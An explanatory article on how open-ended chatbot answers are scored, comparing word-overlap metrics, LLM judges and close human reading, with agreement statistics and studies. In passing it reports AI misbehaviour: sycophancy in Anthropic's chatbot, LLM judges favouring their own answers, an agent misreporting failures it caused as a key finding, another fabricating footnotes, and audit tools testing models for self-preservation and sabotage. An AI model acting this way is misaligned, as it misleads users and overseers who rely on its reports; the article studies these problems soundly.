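# How open-ended AI answers are judged, by people and by language models

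## Open-ended answers and the ways of scoring them

An open-ended answer is a free-text reply to a question that many different replies could answer well. Examples include advice, explanations, essays and plans, which people often ask chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. Such chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from a huge body of text to continue the text they are given. People who build, buy or study these models need to know how good their answers are. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a program can't score the answers by checking them against one, as it can on a multiple-choice test. Instead, the answers are scored or compared by human raters or by an LLM judge,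 which is a language model instructed to do the same job.

Consider the question "How should I tell my father he can no longer drive?" Questions like it are common: Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that in roughly 6% of conversations with the company's chatbot, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Professionals differ on the opening move. The Alzheimer's Association's *Driving and Dementia* starts with a sympathetic family conversation that stresses the positive and offers other ways to get around. Barbara Resnick, a professor of nursing, always recommends in *How to Help Older Drivers Stay Safe on the Road* that relatives call the driver's healthcare provider first and let the provider be "the bad guy". Cut down to a sentence each, the two approaches might read:

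> Reply A: Talk with him yourself, somewhere quiet, and bring a plan for how he will get around.
>
> Reply B: Ask the doctor to break the news; a professional verdict is easier to accept.

Both are good replies. The Alzheimer's Association lists a doctor's letter among its suggestions and adds that what works for one person may not work for another.

### Why matching words falls short

The cheapest way to score an answer is to compare it with a reference answer, a trusted reply prepared in advance. Exact matching gives credit only for the same string of words, which works for answers like "Paris" or "42". But if Reply A is the reference, Reply B fails, and so does Reply A with one word changed.

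Word-overlap scores are less strict. The best known are BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarization. BLEU finds what share of an answer's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word runs, also occurs in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, with a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. With Reply A as the reference, Reply B matches one word ("a") and no run of two, so its BLEU score is 0. A third reply might say, "Don't talk with him yourself, and don't bring a plan for how he will get around." Fourteen of its 16 words match, as do 11 of its 15 two-word runs, 9 of its 14 three-word runs and 7 of its 13 four-word runs. Its BLEU score is 0.69, even though it gives the opposite advice to the reference.

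This problem was known well before today's chatbots. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of short conversational replies. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orderings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orderings). The best automatic score reached a correlation of 0.36 on Twitter conversations, and none exceeded 0.13 on technical support conversations. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95, so people shared a sense of quality that the scores didn't capture. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) compared BLEU and ROUGE scores with human evaluation across whole dialogue systems and found correlations between −0.71 and −0.88, so the systems people rated higher tended to get lower scores. This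 comparison is less direct than the 2016 one, though, because the automatic scores came from a fixed test set and the human ratings from live conversations.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample. It used 889 prompts for which a user had chosen between two chatbot answers, and had strong language models write five reference answers to each prompt. The answer with the higher BLEU score was the user's choice 74.2% of the time, against 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. With a single reference from a weak model, the figure fell to 60.9%. Overlap with several good answers evidently captures facts and formatting that people care about, but whoever writes the references then makes much of the judgment about what counts as a good answer. For the driving question, someone would need to write a reference for every sound strategy. Resnick also suggests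 that the father donate the car to a beloved grandchild, and a reply built on that idea would score low unless one of the references included it.

### Nuance, usefulness and diversity

"Good" covers several qualities at once. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that their measure of helpfulness combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. That paper gave LLM judging its standard vocabulary. Three qualities are especially hard to judge.

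*Nuance* means drawing the right distinctions and putting the emphasis in the right place. Resnick distinguishes drivers who are uneasy at the wheel in general from those who feel fine on familiar, quiet roads. The second group may keep driving locally while caregivers keep watch. The Alzheimer's Association says that dementia can impair a person's insight into their own driving, so an explanation that would persuade a father with a stiff neck may not persuade a father who has dementia. The Association also treats taking away the keys as a last resort. A reply that listed it as an equal option beside "have a talk" would be poor advice because of its emphasis, even if nothing in it were false. A rater can notice such flaws only by knowing which distinctions matter.

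*Usefulness* is what the asker can do with the answer. Advice to get a doctor's letter is useful to a family whose father forgets conversations, because they can show him the letter again. It is much less useful if he has no regular doctor. Usefulness therefore depends on who is asking, but the rater is usually someone else, who judges the text alone before anyone has tried the advice.

Only a set of answers can have *diversity*. Suppose a thousand people ask the driving question and they all get some version of Reply A. Each answer may deserve a high mark, but the families who needed the doctor's help would never hear about that option. Even an expert rater cannot detect this problem when seeing one answer at a time.

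### The judging formats

A judging format determines what kind of verdict the judge gives and what material the judge works with. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as the original question, the form of judgment wanted, and optional extras such as criteria or reference material.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark, perhaps from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A listwise judge ranks several answers at once. Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is more sensitive, they add, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so 6 systems make 15 pairs and 60 make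 1,770. Pairwise verdicts also don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms, since a tie could mean that both are excellent or that both are useless.

Rubric-based judging adds a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a now common version in which the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, so it doesn't have to decide what separates a 7 from an 8. For the driving question, a rubric might give 2 points for acknowledging what the father is losing, 2 for naming another way to get around, and 1 for saying what to do if he refuses. Reply A gets 2 points out of 5, and Reply B gets none. If a fourth criterion, worth 3 points, is added for involving someone whose authority the father accepts, Reply B wins by 3 points to 2. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has a large influence on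 the result, because adding a criterion can change the winner even when the verdicts on the other criteria stay the same.

Reference-based judging gives the judge a trusted answer for comparison, which helps most where the judge may not know the facts. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a judge of mathematics answers, and it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 first solve each problem separately and gave the judge that solution as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. In *SurveyEval*, Zhao et al. (2025) supplied a human-written survey article on the same topic when judging the overall content of machine-written ones, but judged the outlines by general principles alone. For advice, a single reference causes some of the same trouble as BLEU, because a judge given only Reply A as a reference may mark Reply B down for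 leaving out the quiet talk.

The formats combine freely. A judge can compare two answers criterion by criterion, with or without a reference at hand.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special set of instructions, its prompt. For a pairwise comparison the prompt could be as short as this:

> You will see a question and two replies, A and B. Decide which reply would be more helpful to the person who asked. Consider whether the advice fits the situation and whether the person could act on it. Do not reward length. Explain your reasoning in three or four sentences, then end with a line that contains only the word VERDICT and one of A, B or TIE.

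A program pastes the driving question and the two replies below these instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model first writes its rationale, perhaps noting that Reply A includes preparation for life without the car while Reply B depends on the doctor's cooperation, and then writes the verdict line. The program searches the output for that line and records the letter. The rationale usually plays no further part in the score, although a researcher can read it later to see how the judge assessed an answer.

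Small details of this procedure matter. The plain judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) must put its choice in a fixed bracketed form, and the program takes the last such mark in the output, which is sensible because the rationale may mention both letters before the verdict. Sometimes the judge gives no usable verdict. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 broke the required format 2.5% of the time. Early judges also often favoured whichever answer came first, so the same researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

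In this basic form, the judge relies only on the prompt and what the model learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer judges that gather evidence before they decide, by searching for documents, running code or checking one another's findings. If a reply told the asker to report the father to the licensing office, such a judge could look up whether the office takes reports from relatives.

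### Measuring whether two judges agree

Researchers normally test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. This rate depends heavily on how ties are treated. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the human ones 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included.

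*Rank correlation* suits scores and league tables because it compares the order of items and ignores their marks. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge ranks five chatbots in the same order as people do, except that it swaps the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Kendall's tau counts pairs. In this example, 9 of the 10 pairs are in the same order and 1 is reversed, which gives (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Neither measure changes if the judge marks everything two points too high. That is harmless for a league table, but a serious fault if answers must reach a fixed mark before they are released to the public.

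*Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement rate for chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge used each verdict as often as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose people read 100 answers to the driving question, pass 90 and fail 10. A judge that passes everything agrees with them on 90. Its chance agreement is also 90%, because a judge that always says "pass" matches a 90% pass rate without reading a word. So κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Now compare a judge that passes 85 of the 90 good answers and catches 5 of the 10 bad ones:

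| Judge | Good answers passed (of 90) | Bad answers caught (of 10) | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Reads the answers | 85 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

The agreement rate does not distinguish between these two judges. When most labels are negative, raters can agree often just by saying no. For this reason, *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), which had two people and an LLM label the same 96 papers, reports chance-corrected figures beside the raw percentages.

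Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all verdicts fall into one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. With so little variation, a few mismatches can make kappa negative. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to kappa more broadly because it measures consistency between two sets of labels, when the aim is to be correct. The paper favors averaging the judge's success rates on good and bad answers, which gives 50% for the judge that passes everything and 72% for the judge that reads the answers. This objection is strongest when the right label is known. For open-ended answers, the human verdict is often the only label available, so both figures are useful.

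Published gaps between agreement rates and kappa also need careful interpretation. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and warned that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions with human votes, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this gap, since with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.78. Ties probably account for most of the rest, because the 85% figure leaves out items that people called ties. Zheng and colleagues measured 66% agreement with ties included, which would give a kappa of about 0.49 with the same chance agreement.

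### Which humans

All these measures take human verdicts as the standard, but the humans an LLM judge stands in for may be users, crowd workers or experts. For the driving question, the user is the worried son or daughter, the crowd worker is a stranger paid to rate a batch of answers, and the expert might be a geriatric nurse or an occupational therapist who assesses drivers. Zheng and colleagues used both 58 raters whom they counted as experts (mostly graduate students) and members of the public who voted on a website. *ProxAnn* (2025), which uses an LLM to help evaluate how software groups documents by topic, is unusually clear that the LLM replaces a single crowd worker. The LLM therefore cannot reproduce disagreement among several workers, which is often a sign that something is wrong with a group of documents.

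The choice of raters can change the result completely. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which experts and crowd workers scored the same texts, and the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. A judge that faithfully copied one group's scores would have been almost useless for predicting the other's. Users are another separate group, since they may like an answer that does them no good. Using a language model to do the counting, Anthropic found that its chatbot was sycophantic, agreeing too readily or praising too much, in 25% of conversations about relationships. It warned that what people want to hear can harm them in the long run.

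Researchers take four positions on when an LLM judge can replace human raters. Some think a strong model already agrees with people's preferences about as often as people agree with one another, and can take over most of the rating. Others want people to read a small number of answers closely, because careful readers notice faults and merits that nobody thought to score. A middle position is to have the model score answers by a standard that experts write. The fourth is that researchers can use a model's scores once they have estimated its errors against human ratings and corrected for them.

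## The case for letting an LLM judge stand in for human raters

Supporters point out that human rating is slow and expensive, and that two careful people often disagree about which of two answers is better. If a strong model agrees with a person about as often as a second person would, using the model instead loses little and allows tests that nobody could afford to run with people. Zheng and colleagues, who made the first systematic case for LLM judges, still called human evaluation the "gold standard". They proposed LLM judges as an approximation to it because it is "exceptionally slow and costly".

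### What human ratings cost

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compares the cost of labels from people and from LLMs. The researchers paid $572 for 1,200 labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers finished within hours, but the researchers then had to review the labels and send rejected items back, which took about five rounds. Running GPT-4 with one version of the instructions cost about $4.50 and took eight minutes, and Google's PaLM 2 cost about 15 cents. The paper estimates that LLMs are 100 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than human annotators, including experts. These figures are based on 2024 prices for short labeling tasks.

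Paying raters doesn't guarantee usable ratings either. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for training chatbots on simulated feedback, started with 34 Mechanical Turk workers and kept only the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* measured agreement within groups of annotators on SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two raters. Three experts reached 0.58 and five crowd workers 0.50, while GPT-4o, run with four different prompts, reached 0.76. The model was therefore more consistent than the people, although a judge can be consistently wrong.

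### The founding study

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, roleplay and mathematics. Every question has a follow-up. In one case, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that each sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. Then 58 people compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes.

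The second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question, vote for the better answer, and only then learn which models they were. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers drew a random sample of 3,000.

Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For agreement among humans, the judges are two different people. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement if ties are excluded and 33% if they are included.

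| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, first question | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, first question | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and people, follow-up | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, follow-up | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and Arena voters | 87% | 64% |

The comparison of 85% with 81% made LLM judging respectable. Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, though. With ties included, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of a second person on the first question and slightly behind on the follow-up, so "on par" describes the result better than "superior". (A judge can beat human-human agreement simply by siding with the majority, which any one person often fails to do.)

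Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models that differed widely in quality. A test that includes both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B contains many easy decisions.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreements were probably human mistakes, though some raters may also have given up a sound choice because GPT-4's argument was fluent.

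### From single verdicts to league tables

Most people who use LLM judges want to know which model is better overall, and the early results on that question were even stronger. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* listed MT-Bench scores assigned by GPT-4 alongside ratings computed from human votes in the Arena. For the 20 models that had both, the Spearman correlation works out to 0.97. The two rankings agreed less at the top, where GPT-3.5 came second among the leading four models on MT-Bench but last of the four in the Arena.

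AlpacaEval is a cheap public leaderboard built on this idea. It compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the new model's answer, and the average over all the instructions is the model's win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared these win rates with Arena ratings for 38 models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 after they corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

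Correlations this high partly reflect how varied the models were. On a set of only nine models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) found a correlation with Arena of 0.82 for the corrected AlpacaEval, 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark. Benchmarks with these correlations are still useful for a quick check during development, but several models could rank differently on them than in Arena.

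### Professional work and the 2026 studies

Chatbot questions are fairly easy to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, is a harder test. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own jobs, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, testing one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year for one expert.

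The team therefore also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures give half credit when only one of the two graders being compared declares a tie. A grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%, so the automated grader was about 16 points above that floor and the experts about 21. The automated grader agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's own stronger models, and the team excluded 12 tasks that the grader couldn't grade reliably, such as those that required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader "a full substitute".

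Several studies from 2026 find that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, six people decided whether responses broke a stated rule. The judge agreed with them on 86.7% of the comparisons (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five domain experts relabel samples of its judges' decisions without seeing the judges' labels. On all three judging tasks, agreement between judge and expert fell within the range found between pairs of experts.

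*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reported that an LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge and the experts compared AI-written research reports, a task close to the open-ended judging that matters most. But the study used only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%. That range includes 58%, so the study can't establish that the judge agrees with an expert more often than a second expert would.

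The largest comparison concerns a neighboring task, sorting political texts into categories. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and had 13 LLMs and 165 crowd workers sort them by the same written rules they used themselves. Recent LLMs agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and considerably more often than the crowd workers did. The models also disagreed most on the texts that the researchers disagreed about. When the team clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the people and between people and models, which suggests that much apparent model error comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. But sorting texts by explicit rules is easier to specify than judging whether advice is good, so the result applies only partly to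 judging open-ended answers.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) started with 37 models and concluded that LLM judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. One person supplied all the human labels, so the study cannot show how the judges compare with a second person.

A judge's scores can also correlate highly with human scores and still misstate the gaps between models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, found that the judge's scores correlated better with the human raters' scores than those scores did with each other. But the judge had overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and the paper attributes the stronger correlation to this exaggerated spread.

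### Why a ranking can survive many wrong verdicts

Suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's on 60% of questions, and a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. X wins a verdict when people prefer X and the judge is right (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42), or when people prefer Y and the judge is wrong (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). The judge therefore gives X 54% of the wins, which keeps X ahead but by a smaller margin.

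More generally, if people prefer X on a share p of the questions and the judge errs at a rate e, X's expected win rate is 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). The better model keeps an expected lead as long as e is below one half, but errors shrink that lead, so more questions are needed to keep chance from reversing it. With 100 questions, this judge would put X ahead about four times in five, and with 1,000 it would do so more than 99% of the time. Supporters consider the extra questions worthwhile because each verdict costs so little.

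The argument fails when the errors fall more heavily on one model. Here is the same judge beside one that tends to miss what is good about X:

| Judge | Wrong when people prefer X | Wrong when people prefer Y | Agreement with people | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 30% | 30% | 70% | 54% |
| Uneven errors | 40% | 10% | 72% | 40% |

The second judge agrees with people slightly more often but reverses the correct ranking. Adding questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

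Uneven errors have known causes. Arena (2026), the company that now runs the voting site, reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another cause, using questions with known answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer to a question it gets wrong. As a result, models weaker than the judge score too high and stronger ones too low. This is a problem when the test is meant to show whether a new model has overtaken the old ones.

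On a scale with more than two levels, a judge can rank two models in the wrong order even if it treats every model alike. If model X's answers all deserve 2 out of 3, while 30% of model Y's deserve 3 and the rest deserve 1, X's true average is 2 and Y's is 1.6. A judge that scores every 1 and 3 correctly but marks half of the 2s down to 1 will give X an average of 1.5 and leave Y at 1.6. This reversal can't happen with pass/fail scores, as long as the judge treats all models alike and passes good answers more often than bad ones. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that limits of this kind exist even when everyone agrees on the scale, and that no averaging or combination of judges removes them.

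Real LLM judges can be more reliable across many responses than on any single one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of traits such as deference and guardedness. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for individual responses, and averaging the ratings for each model improved them substantially. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) likewise found that LLM judges could rank models consistently on mathematics problems, but advised against relying fully on any single verdict.

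The most direct test is recent. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 Arena votes on nine AI systems and had five current models judge the same pairs of answers. Agreement on single verdicts was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. Part of the reason is that the researchers had left out human ties but let the judges declare them, so each tie counted as a disagreement. For 23 pairs of systems the human votes showed a clear winner, and the judges did very differently on these:

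| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs with a clear conclusion (of 23) | Conclusions that matched the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 14 | 7 |

The averaging argument held almost perfectly for Flash-Lite and Haiku. Each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reliably match the human result on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs took 50 or more human votes to reach a reliable result. The argument failed for Luna, which did not reliably match the human result on 16 pairs even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts. The larger Claude models did worse than Haiku. Han and Kim take this to mean that the larger models' preferences are further from those of Arena voters, not that their verdicts are less correct.

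Without human votes, it is hard to tell which sort of judge you have, because agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Luna. A good record on one benchmark doesn't resolve this either, since Norman and colleagues found that the ranking of judges changed between MT-Bench and two other test sets.

LLM judges have produced some of their worst rankings in specialist subjects. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they generally agreed with medical specialists on the best tool but ordered the others quite differently. Kendall's tau averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, the Spearman correlation between LLM and human rankings was typically no higher than 0.35,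 and changing the judge often changed the order of the models.

### What cheap judging makes possible

Even Arena, which relies on human votes, added automatic scores to its leaderboards in July 2026 to give new models an immediate rating while the votes accumulate.

The savings matter most when there would otherwise be hardly any testing. An alignment audit looks for behavior such as deception or flattery, which may appear in only a few of many conversations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model, the auditor, puts the model under test in realistic situations and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. The judge picks out the transcripts that seem most worrying for people to read, although people may never see a problem that the judge misses. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment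 of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version developed with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, now includes more than 170 starting scenarios.

Petri explores widely, while a companion tool called Bloom measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a model studies a description of the behavior, invents situations that might provoke it and plays them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The first results cover 16 models and four behaviors, including self-preservation and sabotage, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behavior, or 19,200 transcripts in total. At ten minutes each, a person would need 3,200 hours to read them, whereas the team designed and generated the four tests in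 a few days.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 is wide, from roughly 0.74 to 0.93, and picking the best of 11 results probably overstates the agreement somewhat. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, which suits a tool that mainly counts transcripts scoring 7 or more. In the few cases where one of Opus and the human gave a high score and the other a low one, Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error. These disagreements involved highly technical transcripts and borderline behavior that people could interpret either way.

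The researchers also tested the whole system on models with a known quirk, which they created by secretly instructing a model to behave oddly in one of ten ways. Bloom's scores separated the instructed model from the same model without the instructions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts themselves and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to do so.

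## The case for people reading a few answers closely

The researchers could tell from Bloom's scores that the test for self-promotion hadn't worked, but they learned why only by reading the transcripts. Some critics of LLM judges think such reading should come first whenever answers are open-ended, even if people then cover a few dozen answers instead of thousands. They argue that only someone who would use an answer can tell how useful it is, and that a developer can't learn what to fix from a score alone. They also think using LLM judges is circular. If nobody yet knows whether a model can make fine judgments about advice or research, its verdicts on other models' advice and research are doubtful too.

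### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tried close reading on its own employees' tasks. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI agents three tasks from everyday work and counted a task as done only if the result was good enough to use in practice. None of the results met that standard, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

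For the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked and looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Someone who didn't know roughly what the growth figures should be, as Ho did, might well have passed it. Next, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the article was readable, but Ho preferred to rewrite it from scratch. No single fault was serious, and a grader using a rubric might have taken off a point or two for each, but together the faults meant that the draft saved no work. In the third task, ChatGPT's browsing agent copied an article into a publishing tool and made up the footnotes.

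Ho deliberately gave up some rigor for realism. Ho argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks because a program has to grade them quickly, so high scores may be weak evidence of how well a model handles messy work. Ho's main example is GDPval, where GPT-5.2 had matched professionals while AI's effect on the economy remained small. The example fits the argument only partly, since human experts gave GDPval's main verdicts. If GDPval's tasks are too tidy, judging the answers more carefully won't fix that.

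In October Epoch expanded Ho's trial into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Six models attempted each task once, without human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get.

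In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a rubric that lists the items on which Epoch would evaluate an employee's work. A model's score is the share of those items that its work meets, and at 100% Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model. They report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items.

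Their examples help explain the number. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its report could have earned credit for running the experiment, recording the failures and drawing a conclusion, even though the conclusion was worthless. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but its chart was so crowded that it communicated little. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

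Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A reader has to know the field to recognize a reused idea, and has to understand the results to see that a report has buried the important one.

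Fable 5.2's average of 82% also shows how much an average can hide. A model that did nine of 11 tasks perfectly and failed the other two completely would have the same average, but Epoch could hand nine tasks over to that model and none to Fable 5.2.

In October, however, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test difficult, but it also makes it less surprising that they fail every remaining task.

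### Whether the scores measure quality

A judge is reliable if it gives Reply A an 8 every time, and valid if an 8 means that the advice is good. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly examining their validity. Most of the early support came from *convergent validity*, meaning that a new measure gives similar results to an accepted one, in this case human ratings. If human ratings don't capture quality, a judge that reproduces them doesn't either.

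Their main example is SummEval, the benchmark of machine-written summaries. Its human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and they saw five summaries side by side. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three later papers asked LLM judges to score the same quality:

| Who scored fluency | Definition of fluency | Scale | What the rater saw |
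|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval's human raters | Quality of individual sentences | 1–5 | Five summaries together |
| LLM judge, first paper | The paper's own, including spelling and word choice | 1–3 | One summary |
| LLM judge, second paper | The original, with "disfluency" as the lowest mark | 1–5 or 1–100 | One summary |
| LLM judge, third paper | None | A choice between two, or 1–10 | Two summaries, or one |

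"Disfluency" usually refers to a problem with speech, so even the paper that kept the original definition made it less clear by using that word. When definitions are this unclear and a model judge's scores correlate with human scores, it is hard to tell what the two agree about. Both may reflect a general sense that some summaries are better written.

Other research that Chehbouni and colleagues cite suggests that LLM judges often follow their own understanding of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they mix up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Mixing up criteria is a failure of *discriminant validity*, the ability of a measure to keep one quality apart from another. A judge that scores replies to the driving question for tact might mostly be rewarding smooth prose. A stricter test would be *predictive validity*, which here means whether the families who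 follow highly rated advice have an easier time. Hardly anyone who rates chatbot advice learns what happened to the people who followed it.

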